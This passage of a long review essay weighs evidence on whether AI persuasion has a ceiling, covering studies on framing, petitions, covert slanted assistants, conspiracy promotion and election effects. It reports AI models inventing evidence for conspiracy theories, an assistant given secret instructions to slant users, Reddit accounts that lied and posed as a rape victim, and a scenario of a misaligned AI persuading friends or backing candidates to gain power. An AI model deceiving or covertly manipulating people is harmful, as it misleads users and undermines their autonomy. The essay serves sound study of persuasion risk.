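| Gemini 3 | 16 points | 14 points |
| Grok 4 | 10 points | 14 points |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4.1 showed a similar but smaller drop in the first experiment, from 17 points to 13.

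To find out what the models were doing differently, Chen and colleagues had another AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not show larger changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, had the strongest link to opinion change, and GPT-5 used them far more often under the plain instruction. However, the study did not assign these strategies at random. An AI may well suggest a phone call only after someone has started to agree, in which case the change of mind causes the call to action.

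These results weaken the claim that packing in facts is always the best approach. They support framing only modestly, because the plain instruction left the models free to use facts, and they did, while also appealing more to moral values. A capable model may already be reasonably good at choosing when to give a statistic and when to talk about fairness, so telling it to concentrate on one could make it less persuasive.

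In a much smaller study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-5's messages for logic, emotion and authority, Aristotle's three means of persuasion. In 32 conversations, neither logic nor emotion was clearly linked to how far people's views moved, and appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts. The same was true of authority in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. In the British study of rhetoric, however, appeals to expertise received high ratings, perhaps because people approve of such appeals more than they are persuaded by them.

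### Arguing for false conspiracy theories

If facts persuade people, we might hope that true conclusions have an advantage, since more facts support them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Across nine trials of this kind, the reduction averaged 0.45 standard deviations, which is large for research on persuasion.

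Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The ordinary version, with safeguards, changed belief by almost the same amounts in each direction.

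The AI did this partly by inventing evidence. When the model without safeguards argued for a theory, 27% of its relevant checkable claims were plainly false, compared with 12% when it argued against one. People still rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the AI supplied fabricated evidence.

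In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. Requiring truthfulness therefore limits persuasion towards falsehoods much more than anything in the ceiling argument does. The remaining 4.6 points probably came partly from the selection of true facts, since only 6% of the claims were now plainly false. For example, an AI can point out that governments have kept secrets before without mentioning how many people would have to keep this one.

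These experiments cast some doubt on premise 3. Participants were free to reject the AI's premises, many of which were false, but they mostly accepted them. The AI could simply assert things they had no quick way to check, so it didn't need clever reframing to win their acceptance.

After the first experiment, though, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% dropped to 10%. Truth also had an advantage that the averages don't show. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The AI's arguments against the theories also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while its arguments for the theories had little effect on the posts.

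Developers now set some of the limits on such persuasion. When Costello and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, it almost always refused to promote the theories.

### From agreeing to acting

A campaign for the road charge may care more about whether the resident signs its petition than about her rating. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 people in the UK talked to an AI about real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

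In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was again among the best at raising support for a petition, but it was the worst at getting people to sign it.

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All the strategies, with the AI choosing among them | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Asking for gradually larger commitments | 20.6 points |
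| Information about the issue | 16.2 points |

The results for the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. These strategies were stirring up emotion, telling people they are the sort who act on their values, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what one person's action achieves.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a strategy changed people's attitudes and how much it increased signing. The correlation was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment. Both figures are very imprecise because there are so few data points. By a standard calculation, the first is compatible with any true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8. The finding about information is better supported, because conditions in which people reported learning more also changed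 attitudes more, but didn't produce more signatures.

The most likely reason is that the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. If the resident already favours the charge, another fact about buses won't make her sign, but she might sign if the AI asks whether she could spare a minute now.

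This part of the evidence favours the rival view more than the rest does, because the most effective strategies for getting people to act didn't mainly give them reasons to agree. They weren't frames in the narrow sense either. "When will you sign it?", for example, doesn't redescribe any facts and has no premise to reject. But the advantage was modest, since information alone achieved about two thirds of the best strategy's effect. The type of information may also matter, since the AI that beat professional fundraisers had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

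### Whether framing had a fair test

Someone who believes in the power of framing could accept all these results and say that the experiments tested the wrong thing.

The 2025 instructions tested whether language models of that time could persuade people better by reframing and telling stories than by using facts. Hackenburg and colleagues say these strategies might work better for humans, for example because people see AI as less empathic. The human conversations from 2026 count somewhat against this explanation, since stories and listening gave human persuaders no advantage either. But those were text chats of about 15 minutes with strangers, while deep canvassers normally talk to people face to face.

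The experiments also never isolated equivalence framing, the rival view's best candidate for persuasion without premises. None of the eight instructions told the AI to keep the facts the same and change only the wording. An AI told to give information can still say that nine households in ten would pay nothing, so the information condition may have contained many frames. A fairer test would give two AIs the same list of facts about the charge and let only one search for the most favourable wording for each fact. I haven't found an experiment like this on human listeners.

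Surveys may also favour information. Participants in the 2025 experiments talked to the AI for nine minutes on average, although they could have left after two turns. Somebody paid to discuss road charges has time to read 20 claims. A frame's main advantage is that it works in a few seconds, which matters much less when an AI already has the person's attention.

Most of the experiments measured opinions immediately, which could put stories at a disadvantage. People tend to remember stories longer than statistics, so the ranking of the eight instructions might be different a month later.

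These objections mean that framing could still be far more powerful than argument, but they don't turn the results into evidence that it is. People who expect this still need an experiment that shows it.

### Slant in an assistant people already use

Framing might work best when people don't expect persuasion. An AI assistant that the resident uses every day could speak favorably of the road charge whenever she asks about buses or parking. It could do this for months, and she wouldn't be watching for it.

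Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant with web search, voice and other standard features, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do this only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others kept the normal assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

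The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

This was partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted assistant had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary, along with suggested topics about money, and the figure rose to 60%. They had picked basic income because it touches on everyday matters such as work and bills. Abortion would have been a much harder choice, since it came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

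Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. Among people who received the hidden arguments because of the instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. When the assistant brought up basic income, it devoted a median of 54 words to the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Someone who saw the message in two to four conversations would therefore have read between about half as much and the same amount in total. So text spread across several conversations seems to persuade less than the same amount in one discussion. Some of the effect may also have worn off, because it was larger (0.10) among people who had talked about a relevant subject in the last day before the final survey, but that comparison isn't randomised, so the evidence is only suggestive.

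The hidden version made people suspicious slightly more than it changed their minds. Its users were a little more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it. This undermines the idea that subtle slant goes unnoticed, but a rating 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale doesn't mean many people had worked out what was happening.

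A less publicised part of the same project is closer to a test of emphasis framing. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave half of them a more positive view of it and the rest a balanced account of its benefits and harms. The positive slant shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, from an assistant that people had no particular reason to distrust. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that slant can be fairly effective when people bring up the subject, and that the main obstacle in the eight-week experiment was that participants saw too little of it.

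Writing assistants avoid this obstacle because the user has already chosen the subject. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. If the resident is writing to her councillor about the charge, an assistant can keep offering to finish her sentences with praise for it, starting from the first line. She may come to believe the suggestions partly because choosing to accept them makes the words feel like hers.

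AI can slant a conversation without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models on everyday topics, such as mental health and marketing. Another AI labelled 7,657 of the replies for 40 persuasion techniques and found at least one in all but three. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of the labelled replies and framing in 34%. Of popular Reddit comments on the same topics, 63% contained at least one technique and about 5% used framing.

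These numbers are less alarming than they seem, because the audit counted giving evidence and encouraging someone as persuasion techniques, so a reply had to be very bare to avoid them all. Longer replies also have more room for techniques. Because the users were simulated, the audit couldn't measure whether anyone's views changed. It does show that current assistants mix framing with reasons by default, which makes the two hard to separate in any experiment that compares one instruction with another.

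### Signs of a plateau

If persuasion has a ceiling near human level, AI's gains should shrink as it approaches that ceiling. Some early results fit this pattern. A 2025 study in which 24 language models wrote single political messages found diminishing returns to model size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) then combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations).

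The meta-analysis was out of date within a year. It covered studies available by May 2025, with models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of its 12 estimates came from single messages instead of conversations. Results also varied widely: AI won in some studies and lost in others, which the average doesn't show. Since then, AI has beaten champion debaters in text conversations. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. An earlier study in a similar setting, using an older Claude model, had found no significant difference. Any ceiling on AI's persuasiveness is therefore higher than it appeared in early 2025.

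Persuasion also rises more steadily with model scale in conversations than it seemed to in single messages. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a further 1.6 points of persuasion. The trend shows no plateau, but the gains are slow, and a hundredfold increase would add only 3.2 points. Among commercial models alone, the gain per tenfold increase was 0.3 points, with a margin of error that included both zero and 1.6.

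Training methods made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though they were probably about the same size. A small open model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when the reward model chose its replies.

It isn't clear which kind of training works best. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations added almost nothing to their persuasiveness, whereas the reward model made open models clearly more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found roughly the opposite. In their experiment, 835 people read texts on ten issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, and further training on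 pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. But the comparison was with a model they had first trained on conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may have come from undoing the damage done by that earlier training.

The largest effects may have grown little since 2025. The best combination in the 2025 experiments had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, while the newer systems in the 2026 experiments averaged 13.9. This comparison is loose because the issues and participants were different and the first figure came from picking the most persuasive of many conditions. The models improved greatly at mathematics and programming in the meantime, but there is no sign of a similar improvement in how far they could move an average listener in 15 minutes.

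People's average rating can level off because everyone has moved about as far as they will, or because many people aren't moving at all. Moore and colleagues asked 84 people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. Of these, 44 barely changed their view during the conversation. The other 40 shifted a long way in the first few messages, then drifted partly back.

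## Refusing to be moved, and refusing to listen

Even a more skilful arguer than GPT-5 might have failed to move some of the 44 people who barely changed their views. People can give a message no weight, however good it is, or never read it. In principle, either response stops both a sound argument and a well-chosen frame from persuading them.

### What people check before they believe

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues set out the idea of epistemic vigilance, the checking of messages and their sources, in a 2010 paper of that name. When the AI praises the road charge, the resident can consider whether it is well informed and acting in her interests, and compare its claims with what she already believes. Sperber and colleagues expect such checks to have evolved because everyone depends on other people's knowledge, but speakers often gain by misleading. If listening had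 usually harmed listeners, natural selection would have favoured people who didn't listen.

Hugo Mercier, one of the six, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool and that mass persuasion mostly fails. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, worked in places where hostility to Jews was already common but backfired where it wasn't. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Mercier also thinks that tired or distracted listeners reject what they hear by default, so an AI couldn't persuade them by wearing them out.

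This account implies tighter limits on slogans and broadcasts than on good arguments. In Mercier's view, reasons let people accept a claim that their first check would reject, and they work best in conversation, where a listener can object and get an answer. A chatbot can answer millions of people at once, which a television advert can't do, so the failures of past propaganda are a poor guide to how persuasive a chatbot could be.

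Even fraud and cults fit the claim that most people resist persuasion. The computer scientist Cormac Herley suggested in 2012 that email fraudsters tell absurd stories about Nigerian fortunes on purpose, so that only the rare person who might pay will reply. In the sociologist Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church, about nine in ten people who attended its workshops didn't join. But both examples also suggest that a few people don't resist, and a few may be enough for an AI that can approach everyone.

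The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weaken Mercier's case more, because people in them failed to notice false claims. Costello and colleagues found that people reported trusting AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one, even though it invented more of its evidence when arguing for one. This is probably because people check a claim against what they already know. If the resident knows nothing about traffic in Stockholm, she won't notice that a figure for Stockholm is invented. Epistemic vigilance may therefore protect her firm beliefs fairly well but still be bad at separating true from false in new information.

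### Ignoring arguments on purpose

A person who can't tell good arguments from bad ones could stop responding to either. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) defends this policy against a friend in business, who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments and thought people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unwelcome. Alexander had read unorthodox histories of the ancient world and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, then the replies to the rebuttals. He reasoned that if false arguments on a subject sound as good to him as true ones, sounding good is no evidence of truth, so he should keep his prior and defer to the experts.

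Bayes' rule shows how this works against arguers of different skill. After the resident hears a convincing case for a claim,

odds that it is true = prior odds × P(convincing case if true) ÷ P(convincing case if false).

Suppose she starts at 30%, and each arguer below chooses a position without regard to whether it is true. The percentages for the arguers are invented.

| Arguer | Makes a convincing case when the claim is true | The same, when it is false | Her belief if the case convinces | Her belief if it doesn't |
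|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |
| Skilled debater | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| Far better AI | 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% |

Against an arguer that could make anything sound convincing, she should stay at exactly 30%, whatever it tells her.

This limits argument more directly than anything in premises 1 to 3 of the ceiling argument. If she gives a source's arguments no weight, it doesn't matter how many schemas there are, how well the AI explains each step or how hard she would find it to reject a premise. Greater intelligence doesn't help the AI unless it can hide that intelligence. If the AI wrote like the neighbour and she mistook it for a neighbour, a convincing case would move her to 63%. So she is safer deciding whether to listen based on who is speaking than on how clever the argument sounds.

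The policy is only for arguments she can't check, which tend to be about distant or abstract matters such as ancient history or the far future. She can check the birthday calculation with a pencil, so it makes no difference who showed it to her.

### What refusal costs

The policy blocks true arguments along with false ones. Suppose that when the AI and the resident disagree about something she can't check, the AI is right nine times in ten. By refusing to change her mind, she passes up nine corrections for every mistake she avoids. That makes sense only if an average mistake would do her more than nine times as much harm as an average correction would do her good. A mistaken view of a road charge wouldn't do that much harm, but a mistaken decision to hand over her savings or break with her family could. She might therefore reasonably listen to the AI about traffic and ignore it on decisions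 like those.

As AI systems improve, people also lose more by refusing to listen to them. A business owner who never takes an AI's advice may lose customers to one who does. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a harm to society, in which people who fear manipulation may listen only to views that match their own. This habit would keep out bad arguments, but it would also preserve any mistakes they had already made.

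Someone who stops judging arguments still has to decide what to believe, and Alexander's answer is to trust the experts. But a persuader can influence the sources that person trusts. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an AI could target a person's close allies and nearly all the information she sees, and people have often failed to resist a view that the trusted people around them share. The resident could ignore every argument the AI made to her and still come to support the charge because the AI had persuaded her friends and the local newspaper.

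The policy protects her less well against framing. To ignore an argument, she has to notice that someone is making one, and "nine in ten households would pay nothing" sounds like information. Stories and a friendly tone don't look like arguments either. She may even become easier to influence in these ways, because once she judges the speaker instead of the reasons, a speaker gains more by seeming honest and kind. Learned helplessness therefore reduces how far argument can persuade her but leaves the limit on rhetoric roughly unchanged. The rival view predicts the same pattern, but here it comes from the listener's choice, not from how arguments work.

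Refusing to hear a source at all would block both its rhetoric and its arguments. A less drastic precaution is to wait before acting. Much of the effect of a conversation with an AI fades within a month, so a resident who waited a few weeks before signing anything would probably escape much of the influence of both.

### Whether people discount AI

The simplest policy of this kind is to distrust whatever an AI writes. Experiments suggest that people don't follow it, even when they know they are talking to an AI.

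In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a version of Claude argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. It introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human participant. Across both groups, it moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between the groups was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Admitting to being an AI therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by less than a fifth, if at all. After five weeks there was still no detectable difference. Some people in the "human" group may have guessed that they were talking to an AI, which would have hidden part of any effect of the label. But Chen and colleagues cite three other studies from 2025 in which labels also made little difference.

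*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, a Tech Policy Press article about a similar study, explains that if AI persuaded people because they saw it as objective, it would lose its power as soon as its reputation suffered. The study found little evidence that people responded to the AI's identity, so the messages themselves are the more likely cause. A scandal about biased chatbots might therefore protect people less than one would hope.

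Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed topics such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought its opinions were fixed in its code, so they saw little point in arguing. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, which may be why this result differs from the one on immigration. Still, it suggests that staying silent is a poor way to resist persuasion, because people who don't bother to object may also not work out what is wrong with the argument.

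Suspicion of bias seems to protect people better than a label does. Velez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies: DiGiuseppe and Robison found that chatbots persuaded less when people saw them as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand found that a brief lesson about AI helped people resist political persuasion. But Velez's own experiment shows that this defence can be weak. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher for bias, yet it still changed their views far more than the hidden persuasion did.

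### Getting a hearing

A chatbot that people can't resist in conversation has no effect on those who never start one. Across a population,

total effect = number of people reached × average effect on each.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Under the bell-curve estimate for political ads, the best of a billion would be only three to five times as persuasive as a typical one. A campaign could gain more by showing an ordinary ad to ten times as many people.

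Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to reach people with a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook, inviting people to talk to one. The first campaign cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. The second offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, if each had the same lasting effect as in the experiments, 57,000 votes.

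The estimate that AI costs less per vote than traditional campaigning ($48 to $74 against $100) depends partly on these advertisements, and its assumptions favor the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot's conversations would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that video ads would keep only 1% of their effect. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of 12 experts. The median guess was 14%, which would lower the cost of ads to about $7 per vote. Stronger models narrow the gap only a little. When Chen and colleagues tested newer ones on the same immigration question, the immediate effect was 20 percentage points, up from about 13. If the larger effect lasted equally well, the chatbot's cost per vote would fall by about a third.

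Persuaders could avoid paying for advertising by waiting for people to bring up politics with a chatbot themselves. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Velez and colleagues, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Velez and colleagues add that the people who bring up politics are probably the most politically engaged, whose attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

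### The dispute of autumn 2026

Within a few months of the finding that AI could beat champion debaters, several writers asked why nobody could see the effects. Simon argued in September that getting attention is only the first bottleneck, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. Simon expects such bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future and hold back good uses as well as bad ones, since a chatbot that could help people quit smoking can do so only if they talk to it.

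Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. If the ads had won over many voters late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to send text messages reported that 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and that 10% to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Tadepalli also mentions OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

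Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are persuasion in "easy mode". Participants agree to pay attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. Chen and colleagues similarly noticed in their transcripts that people from the survey site seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through the advertisements. But many people seem happy to keep talking to a persuasive chatbot once they start. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues stayed for seven turns on average, although they could have left after two with their full fee.

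The evidence from the midterms is weaker than it looks. AI-made videos can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can, and the effect of chatbots that did hold conversations would have been hard to detect in the results. Suppose a campaign had texted every voter, 1.7% had replied, and each conversation had been as effective as the open one about basic income, which shifted votes by 21 percentage points. The campaign would have gained about a third of a point, far less than the polls' four-point error. Even persuading every person who replied would have gained it less than two points.

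Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but also complains that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. Experiments use models that are already out of date, and ethics rules stop researchers from testing what an unscrupulous persuader would do.

One team broke those rules, and its results count against the idea that AI persuades only in the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum Change My View, with comments written by GPT-4o. Linch reports that the accounts did better than about 98% of human users. In OpenAI's own test, where raters judged arguments of the same kind, the model had reached only about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The people who read the comments were unpaid and had not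 been told that an AI might be involved. But they had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so the AI already had the attention that campaigns struggle to get. Only about 1% of replies on the forum change anyone's view, so beating most users is also a modest achievement.

People have only recently begun using AI to persuade, and it may become easier to reach an audience this way. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Someone who asks a chatbot about the road charge has already given it the attention a persuader would otherwise have to win.

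So far, the gap between experiments and elections supports a limit on access but provides very little evidence about a ceiling on persuasion. Evidence for a ceiling would be that people who gave an AI their attention in ordinary life were persuaded about as far as a skilled human could have persuaded them, and no further. The closest test so far is the Zurich accounts, which did better than nearly all the humans around them. The gap counts against calling today's AI superhuman in Linch's broad sense, which includes winning attention. A good canvasser has to keep people at the door, and no chatbot has yet been shown to keep people's attention better than a person can.

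## What the best human persuaders show about the ceiling

A few founders of religions, demagogues and confidence tricksters have held their followers' attention for a lifetime and changed them far more than a 14-minute chat about a road charge does. Some writers on AI take them as evidence that the ceiling on persuasion is very high, since whatever a human has done must be possible.

### Combining the great persuaders

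The argument runs as follows.

1. Some people have persuaded others far better than almost anyone else could.
2. Different persuaders move different listeners, so most people are susceptible to someone.
3. An AI could learn all these persuaders' skills and use whichever suits the listener.
4. So it would be more persuasive than any one of them.

Scott Alexander made part of this case in reply to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The blogger could imagine an AI becoming as good at founding cults as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could start a "super-cult" that attracted people who normally dislike cults. Alexander answered that people stop calling a movement a cult once its founder surpasses Hubbard. He placed Hitler a level above Hubbard, and Muhammad above Hitler. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends and had united Arabia under his rule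 by the time he died. Alexander said he wasn't calling Muhammad evil or manipulative.

Alexander also thinks that anyone who sets the limit at the most extreme case seen so far has to justify it. The lowest possible temperature, for example, is far below that of any winter in Athens, though Socrates might have supposed that nothing could get much colder. Physicists found the actual limit through experiments and theory.

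The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz developed the third step in 2024. His imagined AI starts by imitating the best human persuaders. It can then think for as long as it needs before each reply, test possible replies on simulated listeners, and avoid saying anything stupid in anger. Mowshowitz finds it absurd to think such a system would be no better at persuading than a person.

How much an AI would gain by combining persuaders depends on whether they win over different people. Suppose ten great persuaders could each win over 10% of people. If their successes were independent, about 65% of people (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would be won over by at least one. If they all won over the same people, the combination would still reach only 10%. Experiments on ordinary persuasion give conflicting hints. Thibodeau and Flusberg found that people's responses to one type of frame didn't predict their responses to another, but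 Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the same arguments tended to do well with everyone. The AI would also have to choose the right approach early, because a listener who has seen through one attempt will be warier of the next.

The first step is less secure than it looks because the size of a movement is a poor measure of its leader's skill. The party that became the Nazis had about 55 members when Hitler joined in 1919. If each member had recruited just one person a year, the party would have doubled every year and had about 900,000 members after fourteen years, which is close to its actual size when he became chancellor. Hitler's speeches clearly helped, but we can't tell how much from the party's size.

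When researchers measured individual persuaders, they found none who were far better than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that skill varied little among debaters and canvassers. If skill follows a bell curve with that small spread, even a one-in-a-million persuader would move listeners only about 3 points further than a typical member of the same group. This doesn't rule out exceptional persuaders like Hitler, but it suggests that whatever made him exceptional would make little difference in a short text chat about policy.

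### Skill, luck and the wrong decade

The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel doubts that superhuman persuasion exists, because the activity itself partly determines how good anyone can get at it. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can't do better than draw with a careful child. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, and the gap between champions and beginners is several times that size. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks activities with such high ceilings are rare and usually have clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise, all of which persuasion lacks.

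He points out that famous politicians rose to power once or twice, and that there is no good example of anyone doing so repeatedly in different political environments, as you would expect if they were the right person at the right time. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. Salespeople need some skill, but he says that beyond a fairly low level, their results depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

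Luck matters less to a persuader that gets many attempts. Suppose an AI competing with a human has a 52% chance of winning over each listener. The outcome with any one listener is nearly a coin toss, but the AI is almost certain to win over more than half of 10,000 listeners. Luck could therefore ruin an AI's attempt to persuade one minister but make hardly any difference to a chatbot that talks to millions of voters.

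An AI could also try many times to gain political power by backing a range of human candidates and giving more help to those who do well. If each of 300 candidates had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. But candidates in one country compete for the same office and may all fail for the same reason, such as a strong economy. Voters and rival politicians also learn from each attempt and respond when somebody starts gaining power in a new way, whereas a computer doesn't notice an intruder and change its own software.

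One reader accepted Gietelink Oldenziel's argument for mass persuasion but not for individuals. A message to a whole country can use only a few broad facts about its people, so there may be little room to improve it, whereas a message to one person can draw on everything she has written online. Another reader pictured a politician who spends 15 minutes alone with each voter and, without prompting, keeps saying things the voter already believes, and many voters would like such a politician. So far, experiments have found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals, but the AIs in them knew only a few details about each person, not years of their correspondence.

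The same reader argued that people's preferences are often inconsistent, and that an AI could exploit this. Suppose the resident prefers a tram to more buses, more buses to a new car park, and the new car park to a tram. An AI that wants the car park can ask her to compare it with the tram, and she will choose it. The AI has changed what she supports without telling her anything new. But her support is hard to keep, because the next person to talk to her can ask her to compare the car park with more buses, and she will switch again.

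The reader's example of extraordinary political talent was Lyndon Johnson, as portrayed in Robert Caro's biography. Johnson is a reasonable counterexample to the claim that nobody repeats their success, since he dominated the US Senate in the 1950s and pushed major laws through Congress as president in the 1960s. Both achievements depended on persuading legislators he knew well. He was much less successful with the public, which turned against him over Vietnam. His career fits the idea that the ceiling is higher for persuading individuals than crowds. But a Senate leader or president can also grant or withhold favours, so his record overstates what he could do by talking.

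### What evolution has already done

Evolution may have already brought people close to the ceiling. Our ancestors had more children if they could win allies and mates by talking, but skill at algebra gave them no such advantage. This suggests that human brains are better adapted to persuasion than to mathematics, and that AI should surpass humans at mathematics long before it does at persuasion. AI has improved much faster at mathematics than at persuasion since 2025, which fits the prediction. But the person who proposed the argument has doubts about it, because language models already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

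The argument leaves out the fact that evolution also shaped listeners. If speakers and listeners improved together, most attempts at persuasion would fail even if speakers were nowhere near the best possible. Natural selection also worked on speakers who addressed a few dozen people they knew, with brains that ran on a few hundred calories a day. Persuaders without those limits might do better, just as engineers with more fuel built machines faster than cheetahs.

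Listeners' defences may also be badly suited to machines. When a person writes 600 words in answer to a question, the effort suggests that they care, because few people would do it for someone they meant to cheat. An AI writes 600 words to everyone in seconds, so people who still treat length as a sign of goodwill will trust it too much, at least until they learn how little effort it takes.

Another reason to expect slow progress is that developers lack a cheap way to train AI for persuasion. A computer can check a proof, but finding out whether an argument changed people's minds requires talking to them. Developers could use simulated people instead, but the resulting AI might be good only at persuading simulations. A company that used AI to sell products to millions of customers would get plenty of real feedback from their purchases. The lack of training data therefore limits the search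 for more persuasive methods, but only temporarily if somebody is willing to pay for the data.

### What the great persuaders did

The great persuaders seem to have relied very little on winning arguments or finding clever wordings. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, led members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it by befriending them. Muhammad's first converts were people who already knew him, and he later returned with an army to the city that had driven him out. Religions in general have grown largely through high birth rates, conquest and the conversion of rulers, because most adults already hold beliefs that compete with a new one.

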